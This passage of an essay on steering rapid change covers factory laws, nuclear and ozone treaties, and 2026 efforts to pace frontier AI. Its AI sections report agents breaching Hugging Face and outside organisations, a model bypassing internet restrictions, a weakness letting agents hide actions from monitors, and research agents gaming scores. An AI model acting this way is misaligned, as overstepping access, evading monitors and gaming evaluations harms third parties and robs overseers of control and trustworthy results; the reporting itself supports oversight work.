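| 1833 | Wool as well as cotton: nobody under 9, 8 hours for ages 9 to 13, 12 hours for ages 13 to 18 | Four government inspectors |
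| 1844 | 6.5 hours for children, 12 hours for women, fences around dangerous machines | Inspectors, with criminal penalties for unfenced machines |
| 1847 | 10 hours for women and for ages 13 to 18 | Inspectors, but Parliament had to pass further Acts |

The first national law came 18 years after the doctors' inquiry, the first government inspectors after 49 years, and a national ten-hour working day for women and teenagers after 63 years.

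Ignorance explains little of this. According to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*, the visitors who were supposed to enforce the 1802 Act often knew the mill owners. Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that by 1819 magistrates were appointing fewer visitors, the visitors rarely reported, and more owners were failing to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, the rich mill owner who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who still registered. An owner who obeyed the law while his competitors ignored it had higher costs, so even a humane owner had reason to want a rule that bound everyone.

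By the early 1830s the politics had changed. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* credits this to the campaign for political reform and the movement against slavery, whose supporters compared mill children to slaves. Some mill owners also called for better conditions. But the four inspectors had 4,000 mills to cover, and many owners evaded the law. Even if each inspector had visited one mill every working day, they would have needed more than three years to visit them all.

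Opponents predicted that shorter hours would ruin the industry. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that mills earned their entire net profit in the last hour of the working day. British cotton production kept growing after a law shortened hours in 1847, so the fear was badly exaggerated, but it had helped to delay the law.

### Polanyi on the rate of change

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the social theorist Karl Polanyi argued that people often can't choose the direction of economic change but may be able to choose its speed, which can matter just as much. His main example was enclosure, in which English landlords fenced off common land and cropland, often to graze sheep. Wool eventually made the country richer, but sheep needed fewer workers than crops did, and landlords pulled down the houses of people they no longer employed.

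From the 1490s to the 1640s, the English Crown tried to restrain enclosure. Later historians called its laws futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that a law can fail to stop a change and still slow it down, which gives displaced people time to find other work, such as weaving at home. In his view, the harm depended on how fast people lost their livelihoods compared with how fast they could find new ones. His argument is also a reply to the claim that nobody steers large technological changes.

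The principle is plausible, but the example is weak. Polanyi admitted that the laws did not seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure, and that a landlord could sometimes avoid a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field. If the laws were that easy to evade, it is hard to see how they slowed enclosure enough to save the country from disaster. He gave no estimate of how fast enclosure would have gone without them.

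Polanyi called a similar struggle in the nineteenth century the double movement. Mayhew explains in *Markets to Market to Protection*, a review of Polanyi's book, that British governments deliberately extended free markets in labour, land and money. Workers, landowners and bankers responded, without a common plan, by seeking protection from the results, and the factory laws were one such protection. The double movement suggests that societies can correct course without anyone in charge, but Polanyi thought the protections also weakened the market system and contributed to its collapse in the twentieth century.

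Economic historians dispute much of his account:

- Mayhew says he was plainly wrong that the United States had no double movement before 1890.
- Some historians of England disagree with his interpretation of the Speenhamland system, in which parishes added to the wages of poor workers.
- Hejeebu and McCloskey (2004), in *Polanyi and the History of Capitalism*, reject his claim that there were no market societies before the nineteenth century. They say such societies were everywhere, and that in old age he admitted he had failed to make his case.

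This makes him a poor authority for his claim about the rate of change, but it doesn't disprove the claim. Better evidence would have to come from comparing places where the same change happened at different speeds.

### Nuclear weapons

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin. On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. Because the work was secret, almost nobody outside a small group of officials and scientists could discuss what should happen next. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill that an arms race would follow unless they approached the Soviet Union about international control, but they rejected his advice.

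In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons before agreeing on controls.

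Each side asked the other to take the bigger risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to disarm without knowing whether anyone was cheating. More time would probably not have solved this commitment problem. The negotiators had three years before the first Soviet test in August 1949, and Stalin, who had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945, may never have intended to accept a deal that stopped it.

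Over the next 15 years both sides built hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, which cut the warning of an attack from hours to about half an hour. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was frightening even without the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, and it helped to change both governments' minds. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

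The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. The five states that had already tested bombs could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them. The treaty is only one reason the number is so low, since many governments also relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb in 2006.

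The two superpowers were much better at limiting other countries' weapons than their own. Neither wanted more nuclear states, so their interests largely matched on that point. Their own arsenals kept growing, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. The number has since fallen to around 12,000.

### Why ozone went better than climate

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The protocol at first required them only to halve CFC production by the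 end of the century, but later amendments banned it almost completely. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Scientific advisers warned President Johnson in 1965 that carbon dioxide could change the climate. Governments reached the Paris Agreement 50 years later, and by then yearly emissions from fossil fuels had roughly tripled.

Speed can't explain the difference. In the years before 1974 CFC production was growing by roughly 10% a year and fossil fuel emissions by about 4%, so governments did better with the problem that was growing faster. Four other differences explain more:

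- **Producers.** A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Almost everyone burns fossil fuels, and some countries depend on selling them.
- **Substitutes.** Manufacturers could quickly put other gases in spray cans, and they found replacements for most other uses within years. For decades nothing could replace most coal, oil and gas at a similar price. Solar power became over 80% cheaper in the 2010s, which made climate policy much easier.
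- **Costs.** American officials expected the benefits of the Montreal Protocol, mainly fewer skin cancers, to be many times larger than its costs, so the United States had reason to act even if some others didn't. A country that cuts its carbon emissions bears the whole cost and receives a small share of the benefit, and much of that benefit goes to people who aren't born yet.
- **Verification.** Governments could track a few chemicals from a limited number of factories. In 2018 scientists noticed from air measurements that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

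Verification probably matters least of the four, because fuel statistics already give a fairly good estimate of most countries' fossil fuel emissions. The Paris Agreement's larger weakness is that countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

The other three differences affect each other. The threat of regulation gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. DuPont opposed regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986. By then it expected to sell substitutes, and a worldwide limit would create customers for them. In 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members also set up a fund to help poorer countries with the costs. Part of the success therefore came from changing what companies and countries stood to gain.

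Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers, but the costs of restricting it look more like those of climate policy. A company that gives up its most capable system has nothing else to sell that earns as much.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Pace | Main parties | First warning to effective action | What people steered | What they did not steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factories | Output per worker grew under 0.4% a year | Mill owners, workers, reformers | 49 years (1784 to 1833) | Children's working hours | Wages, growth of unhealthy towns |
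| Nuclear weapons | Under 7 years from fission to Hiroshima | Two superpowers and a few other states | 24 years (1944 to 1968) | Spread to more countries | The superpowers' arms race, for decades |
| Ozone depletion | CFC production grew about 10% a year | A few large companies, most governments | 13 years (1974 to 1987) | Nearly all CFC production | Damage from CFCs already released |
| Climate change | Emissions grew about 4% a year before 1974 | Almost everyone | 50 years (1965 to 2015), and only to an agreement | Growth of emissions, price of clean energy | Total emissions, which were still rising after 2015 |

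The two longest lags are in cases where change was slow and conflicts of interest were strong. Factory owners and fossil fuel producers had a lot to lose from early action, and the people who would have gained most were children, foreigners or not yet born. Slow change gave both reformers and their opponents more time. This is good evidence that conflicts of interest can prevent steering, or delay it for generations, even when change is slow.

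Speed can still do harm, because a problem that doubles every two or three years can get much worse during even a fairly short quarrel. Governments took half as long to respond to nuclear weapons as to climate change, but the nuclear problem grew far more in that time. The American stockpile grew from about 170 warheads in 1949 to about 31,000 in 1967, or seven and a half doublings in 18 years. Fossil fuel emissions doubled less than twice in 50 years. The number of warheads is only a rough measure of danger, since a few hundred could already destroy a country.

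None of the four combines very fast change with broad agreement, so they can't show how much harm speed does by itself. The COVID-19 vaccines come closest, and they went well, although scientists had done much of the work beforehand.

The lags also depend on which dates one picks. The Paris Agreement took 119 years if the count starts from the first calculation of the greenhouse effect in 1896. The factory laws took 63 years if the count ends with the ten-hour day instead of the first inspectors. The ozone and nuclear dates, which end with the signing of treaties, are open to similar objections. Four famous cases, picked because they differ in useful ways, can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

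The historical record is also biased because only survivors can study it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived every earlier danger, whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%. This bias hardly affects the evidence from factories, which never threatened the whole species. It affects the evidence from nuclear weapons more, but still only partly, because many people would probably have survived a nuclear war in 1962.

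Near misses are less distorted, because people survive to describe them. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Neither the hotline nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty played any part in his decision. Some of the apparent success in steering nuclear weapons was probably luck.

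## Can rivals agree on a pace?

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs once it expected a worldwide rule to bind its competitors too. In 2026 several frontier AI developers similarly wanted to slow down, or at least to be able to, as long as their rivals did the same. Their attempts are the best evidence so far on whether competing companies and governments can agree on a pace.

### A dropped pledge and a letter

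In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise had lasted less than two and a half years. It bound only Anthropic, and Anthropic itself judged whether the promise was being kept.

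On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

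The letter did not commit its signers to anything, which probably helped it attract signatures. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also acknowledged that no company could realistically drop out of the race alone. Still, a slowdown would need the cooperation of senior researchers, and many of them had now said publicly that they might want one.

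### Companies that paused alone

Between July and September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and that another OpenAI model had bypassed restrictions on its internet access.

OpenAI responded first, pausing frontier training in August and moving resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) describes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI says the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again.

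Amodei then tried to turn these separate decisions into a joint one. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 12 September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

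He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains models as well as how the finished models behave.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

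Anthropic committed only to the first. No company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check that the rival is keeping it. Evaluators could do that checking, though they do not slow anything down by themselves.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Nobody specified what rate of progress would be too fast.

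The commitment on evaluators has only partly held. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. But Mowshowitz, judging from outside the companies, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because they have trade secrets to protect. Protecting secrets does conflict with oversight, since an evaluator who can see everything could carry a valuable method to a competitor, while one who can't might miss the most dangerous project.

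On 20 September OpenAI stopped again, after the model got around its internet restrictions. This time it halted training and most use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not have known that the pause was over.

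Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

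In late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Shelving a release protects customers, but a company can still use the model in its own research. OpenAI announced no end date for the decision and could reverse it at any time.

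These episodes show that a frontier developer can stop quickly when its own systems alarm it. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop to prevent a danger that hasn't appeared yet, or stay stopped for long while others continued.

### Those who refused

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security. On this view, a joint limit adds little if each company holds back its own unsafe products. The argument is reasonable for faults that would embarrass a company or drive away customers, but less convincing for an accelerating race, where every company might judge its own model safe enough while the industry moved too fast for anyone to respond.

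Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejected the call for a slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. But the companies that favoured a slowdown had a financial interest too, since each new generation of models costs more to train and a shared limit would save them some of that money.

President Trump's refusal matters more, because the second and third of Amodei's steps need the US government. In September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November he said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). He argued that the United States leads the world in AI and that the technology is producing extraordinary growth,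 but he acknowledged that it has "some bad elements" that need careful management. He does accept some international agreements on AI. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains.

American companies could not simply make a deal on their own. Competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking antitrust law, which bans cartels, and a joint pause in training looks rather like such an agreement. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages cooperation on safety. It cites a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do so. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Congress could settle this fairly easily by exempting agreements that meet certain conditions,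 although it would have to stop companies from using the exemption to fix prices.

### What governments signed

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could make companies easier to check, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

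The United States and China announced a separate dialogue a few days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and the White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

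Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. This is broader than Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's state news agency was vaguer, reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

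The promise would be very hard to check. From outside, an attack that an officer approved looks the same as one that a computer launched, and an army could remove the need for approval by changing its software. Bessent described no inspections. The promise could still be useful, because neither government has much to gain from an accidental war and each has reason to keep its own machines under control. But because the promise suits both governments, it is weak evidence that they could agree on something that would make one of them give up its lead.

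The two governments were still competing on that question. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, as AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

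Chip controls can help a slowdown by giving American companies enough of a lead to take time for safety work, and Amodei supports them partly for this reason. But the controls also encourage China to build its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips they were still allowed to buy. Foreign inspectors would probably find it harder to count chips made entirely within China.

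### A delay without an emergency

The clearest sign of progress came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, so the company will lose less than six weeks of progress.

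Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

These delays are short compared with the pace of change. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks and 8% in 14 days. But Anthropic acted without an emergency, which OpenAI had not done in August or September. It also did so 11 days after going public. Its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement. Other good news came out that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though they evidently did not panic.

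A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before moving to the next level. OpenAI suggested measuring the levels by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Rivals can't hold each other to a limit they measure differently. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits.

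OpenAI wanted common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. It said its own September pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The two companies nearly agreed on the problem but had not adopted the same rule.

### The calendar of the law

A law could bind all the companies in a country, including those that do not want to slow down, but the main AI laws take effect slowly. The last column below assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, and shows how much longer those tasks would be by each date than in December 2026.

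| Law | What it will require | Start | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers | January 2027 | 1.2 times |
| EU AI Act, first group of high-risk duties | Controls on AI in areas such as hiring and credit | December 2027 | 8 times |
| Illinois law | Audits | 2028 | At least 9.5 times |
| EU AI Act, second group of high-risk duties | Controls on AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2028 | 32 times |

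The EU had planned to start applying its rules for high-risk AI systems in August 2026 and August 2027, but it postponed those dates by 16 and 12 months respectively, partly because the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were not ready. Its separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A delay matters less for rules on hiring software, which spreads gradually, than it would for rules on training dangerous models. None of the laws in the table directly limits how fast developers may improve their systems.

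Amodei's proposals for federal law are meant to avoid this delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls for limits on how fast AI can build its own successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait, and could block the training or release of models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

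Congress would have to pass this rule only once, and it would then apply to each new generation of models. The automatic trading halt in 2010 was similar, because the exchange had worked out its rule in advance. The hard part is deciding what counts as "much more capable". Amodei leaves that to the agency, so nobody can yet tell how many companies the law would cover.

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas AI regulation has become a loud public issue, and business tends to lose influence over such issues. This makes capture less likely but doesn't rule it out. The agency's definition of the frontier needs public scrutiny more than any other part of the law because it would decide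 who benefits.

### A ten-year slowdown

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July, is the most ambitious plan of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues wrote it as a scenario, like their earlier *AI 2027*, but this one describes what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions, but people keep using AI, and the systems keep improving at a slower pace. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the companies have to be more open about their work, and more companies and countries share the power AI brings. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that without such a deal, superintelligence is probably only a few years away.

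A draft treaty shows in more detail how governments might verify an agreement on pace. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners do with them. Such monitoring is feasible at first because very few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are easy to find.

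Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days. A country that secretly kept 1% of that number, or 1,000 chips, would need almost 25 years to complete it, so inspectors could miss those chips without much danger. But if better algorithms made training 2.5 times as efficient every year, then after five years the same 1,000 chips could complete the run in about 90 days, and after ten years about ten chips could.

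A deal that lasts a decade therefore can't rely on counting chips alone. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A few people with a new idea are much harder to find than a data centre. However, researchers need many chips to test their ideas, so a limit on chips would slow progress in algorithms too. The example probably overstates the danger of secret work in the first few years, but that danger would still grow with time.

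Verification is politically difficult too, because inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model might also learn military or commercial secrets. An earlier version of the treaty paper acknowledges this. It also accepts that the United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and some governments might abuse their new powers, but argues that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

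Whether that is right depends largely on how dangerous the race is. Semafor reports that accelerationists dismissed the plan because they do not accept that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. But even a modest chance of catastrophe could justify a long delay, although people would die of diseases that a faster transition might have cured. Amodei takes the danger seriously but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. This objection is strong if one side stops alone, but weaker against a deal that binds both sides, provided that each can detect cheating early enough to catch up.

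Another difficulty is that much would change even if the plan succeeded. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. People would have more time to make AI safe, but most of them would already have lost the bargaining power that comes from their labour. Spreading control among more companies and countries would not necessarily restore it.

The most immediate obstacle is that neither government has agreed to anything like this. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen supports that assessment.

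Some preparation could start without a deal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research. The Toda Peace Institute argues that an agreement among democracies would leave out too much of the world, and wants a United Nations process to design inspections that work between rivals who don't trust each other. A process open to every country would be more legitimate but would probably take longer. In the meantime, the United States and China could test inspection methods on a few data centres.

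### What would count as a working agreement

An agreement on pace would need at least these features:

- It covers every developer at or near the frontier in both the United States and China, including military projects.
- It limits something that everyone measures in the same way, such as the computing power used in a training run or the wait before a new model helps to build the next.
- Inspectors don't need the company's permission to look, and they can report a violation before the next model is finished.
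- Breaking it costs more than the lead a cheat could gain, for instance because the cheat loses access to chips.
- It sets out in advance who can end it and on what evidence.

No step taken by early December 2026 had more than one or two of these. The real test would be whether a company or government kept to the agreement when breaking it could bring an important lead, and let its rivals confirm that it had.

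OpenAI and Anthropic could try a small version of such an agreement without waiting for a treaty, if antitrust law allows it. They could adopt the same 14-day wait, let the same evaluators check both companies' computer logs, and publish the results each time. Two weeks is too short to make much difference to safety, but the trial would show whether either company keeps waiting when the other is about to release a better model.

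## Can AI speed up human decisions as well?

A two-week wait gives people slightly more time. AI might also help them use it better, by finding problems, comparing remedies and negotiating agreements faster than people can. If AI sped up society's responses as much as it sped up the problems, society would be no worse off.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about asymmetric acceleration, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they say AI will probably improve human reasoning overall. AI systems could check facts and arguments, point out attempts at manipulation, forecast the effects of a policy and suggest better rules. They could also go through incident reports that nobody has time to read, or search a draft law for loopholes before companies find them.

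AI could help even if it sped up only part of the process. In the earlier example, a response takes 24 months, with six to notice a problem, 12 to decide and six to act. If half of the decision stage is analysis and drafting, and AI does that part ten times faster, the total falls to 18.6 months. A problem that doubles every four months would then grow 25-fold instead of 64-fold. If AI also helped people notice it in one month instead of six, the problem would grow only 11-fold.

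Forecasts are easier to check than most advice because they can eventually be compared with what happened. Tournaments can score people and AI systems on the same questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a system with a good forecasting record could earn trust on questions that are harder to verify. But a record on five-year forecasts takes five years to build, and success on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Officials also want to know what each of several policies would do, but they will adopt only one, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

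### Automated alignment research

The clearest measured speed-up is in AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain the model, tested each one for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results.

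The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about one further test. On that hidden test, their top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten faults. The fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a fix, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running a team of five agents for that long costs roughly $130, at about $4 an hour per agent and not counting the chips used for training, while each researcher earned $150 an hour.

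Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts and was probably partly due to luck. A smaller trial is more relevant to the future because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The fully trained version that Anthropic released scored 72%.

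In every case the agents had a ready-made way to measure the fault. More serious faults might appear only when a system works alone for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. AI would then speed up the problem more than it speeds up the response.

Another AI system caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Nobody knows how many cases it missed, and these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

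*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even agents with no hidden aims could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Such an assessment requires judging how much a laboratory test reveals about a system's behaviour in the world, which people are not reliably good at. Agents trained on human approval also learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss.

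Large amounts of evidence can also mislead. If ten independent tests would each miss a dangerous system 30% of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a blind spot, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. AI-generated research may be especially prone to this problem, because the same model may have designed all ten tests. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but researchers might discover a flaw in these tests only after the release of a dangerous system.

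AI can already help people find a remedy faster when they have a good test for the fault. People still have to design the test and decide whether passing it is enough, which are often the harder parts.

### Group decisions and AI delegates

In the early 2000s, Americans began to question the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Public consultations eventually produced a new formula that doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this case to ask whether AI could make public deliberation faster.

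Their main evidence is an earlier experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It used an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to simulate an election, chose the winning statement, and revised it after the members criticised it.

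The 5,734 participants generally preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%, a modest advantage. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the findings held in a virtual assembly representative of the British population.

The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But a round still took about 15 minutes, because people had to read, write and rank. Running thousands of such groups at once, without having to find mediators, would save more time. Even then, drafting statements probably didn't take up much of the 20 years spent on kidneys.

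Some critics object to the goal of designing discussion to reach consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should be designed to end that way. The public may also have doubts. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a less encouraging survey of 1,850 Germans about AI in deliberation, although the respondents did not judge any AI output.

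*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that also aims to save participants' time. An AI delegate interviews its user and then joins debates while the user is away. By May 2026, 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

The delegates sounded more alike than their users probably were. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words. Opinions varied more when delegates first interviewed their users about the topic, but interviews take up the time the delegates were supposed to save. The statements that won the delegates' votes were also vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on.

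Only 8 of 91 users had corrected an opinion given in their name. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but many may not have looked. The website was small and its users were volunteers, and Low and colleagues did not test whether its debates led to better or faster decisions.

### Could cheap bargaining settle conflicts?

The most ambitious hope is that AI delegates could negotiate in addition to debating. Suppose a data centre disturbs 1,000 households, each of which would pay $300 a year for quiet, and soundproofing costs $100,000 a year. Quiet is worth $300,000 a year to the households, so a deal would benefit everyone. But if organising it takes $400 worth of each household's time, it won't happen. The deal might happen if delegates could do the work for $1 per household.

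The economist Ronald Coase argued long before AI that people can often bargain their way out of such conflicts if bargaining is easy enough. Bargaining is usually hard when there are many parties. A dispute among 200 parties involves 19,900 pairs, far more than human negotiators could talk through. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a huge workforce of AI brokers finding deals that people would never have discovered.

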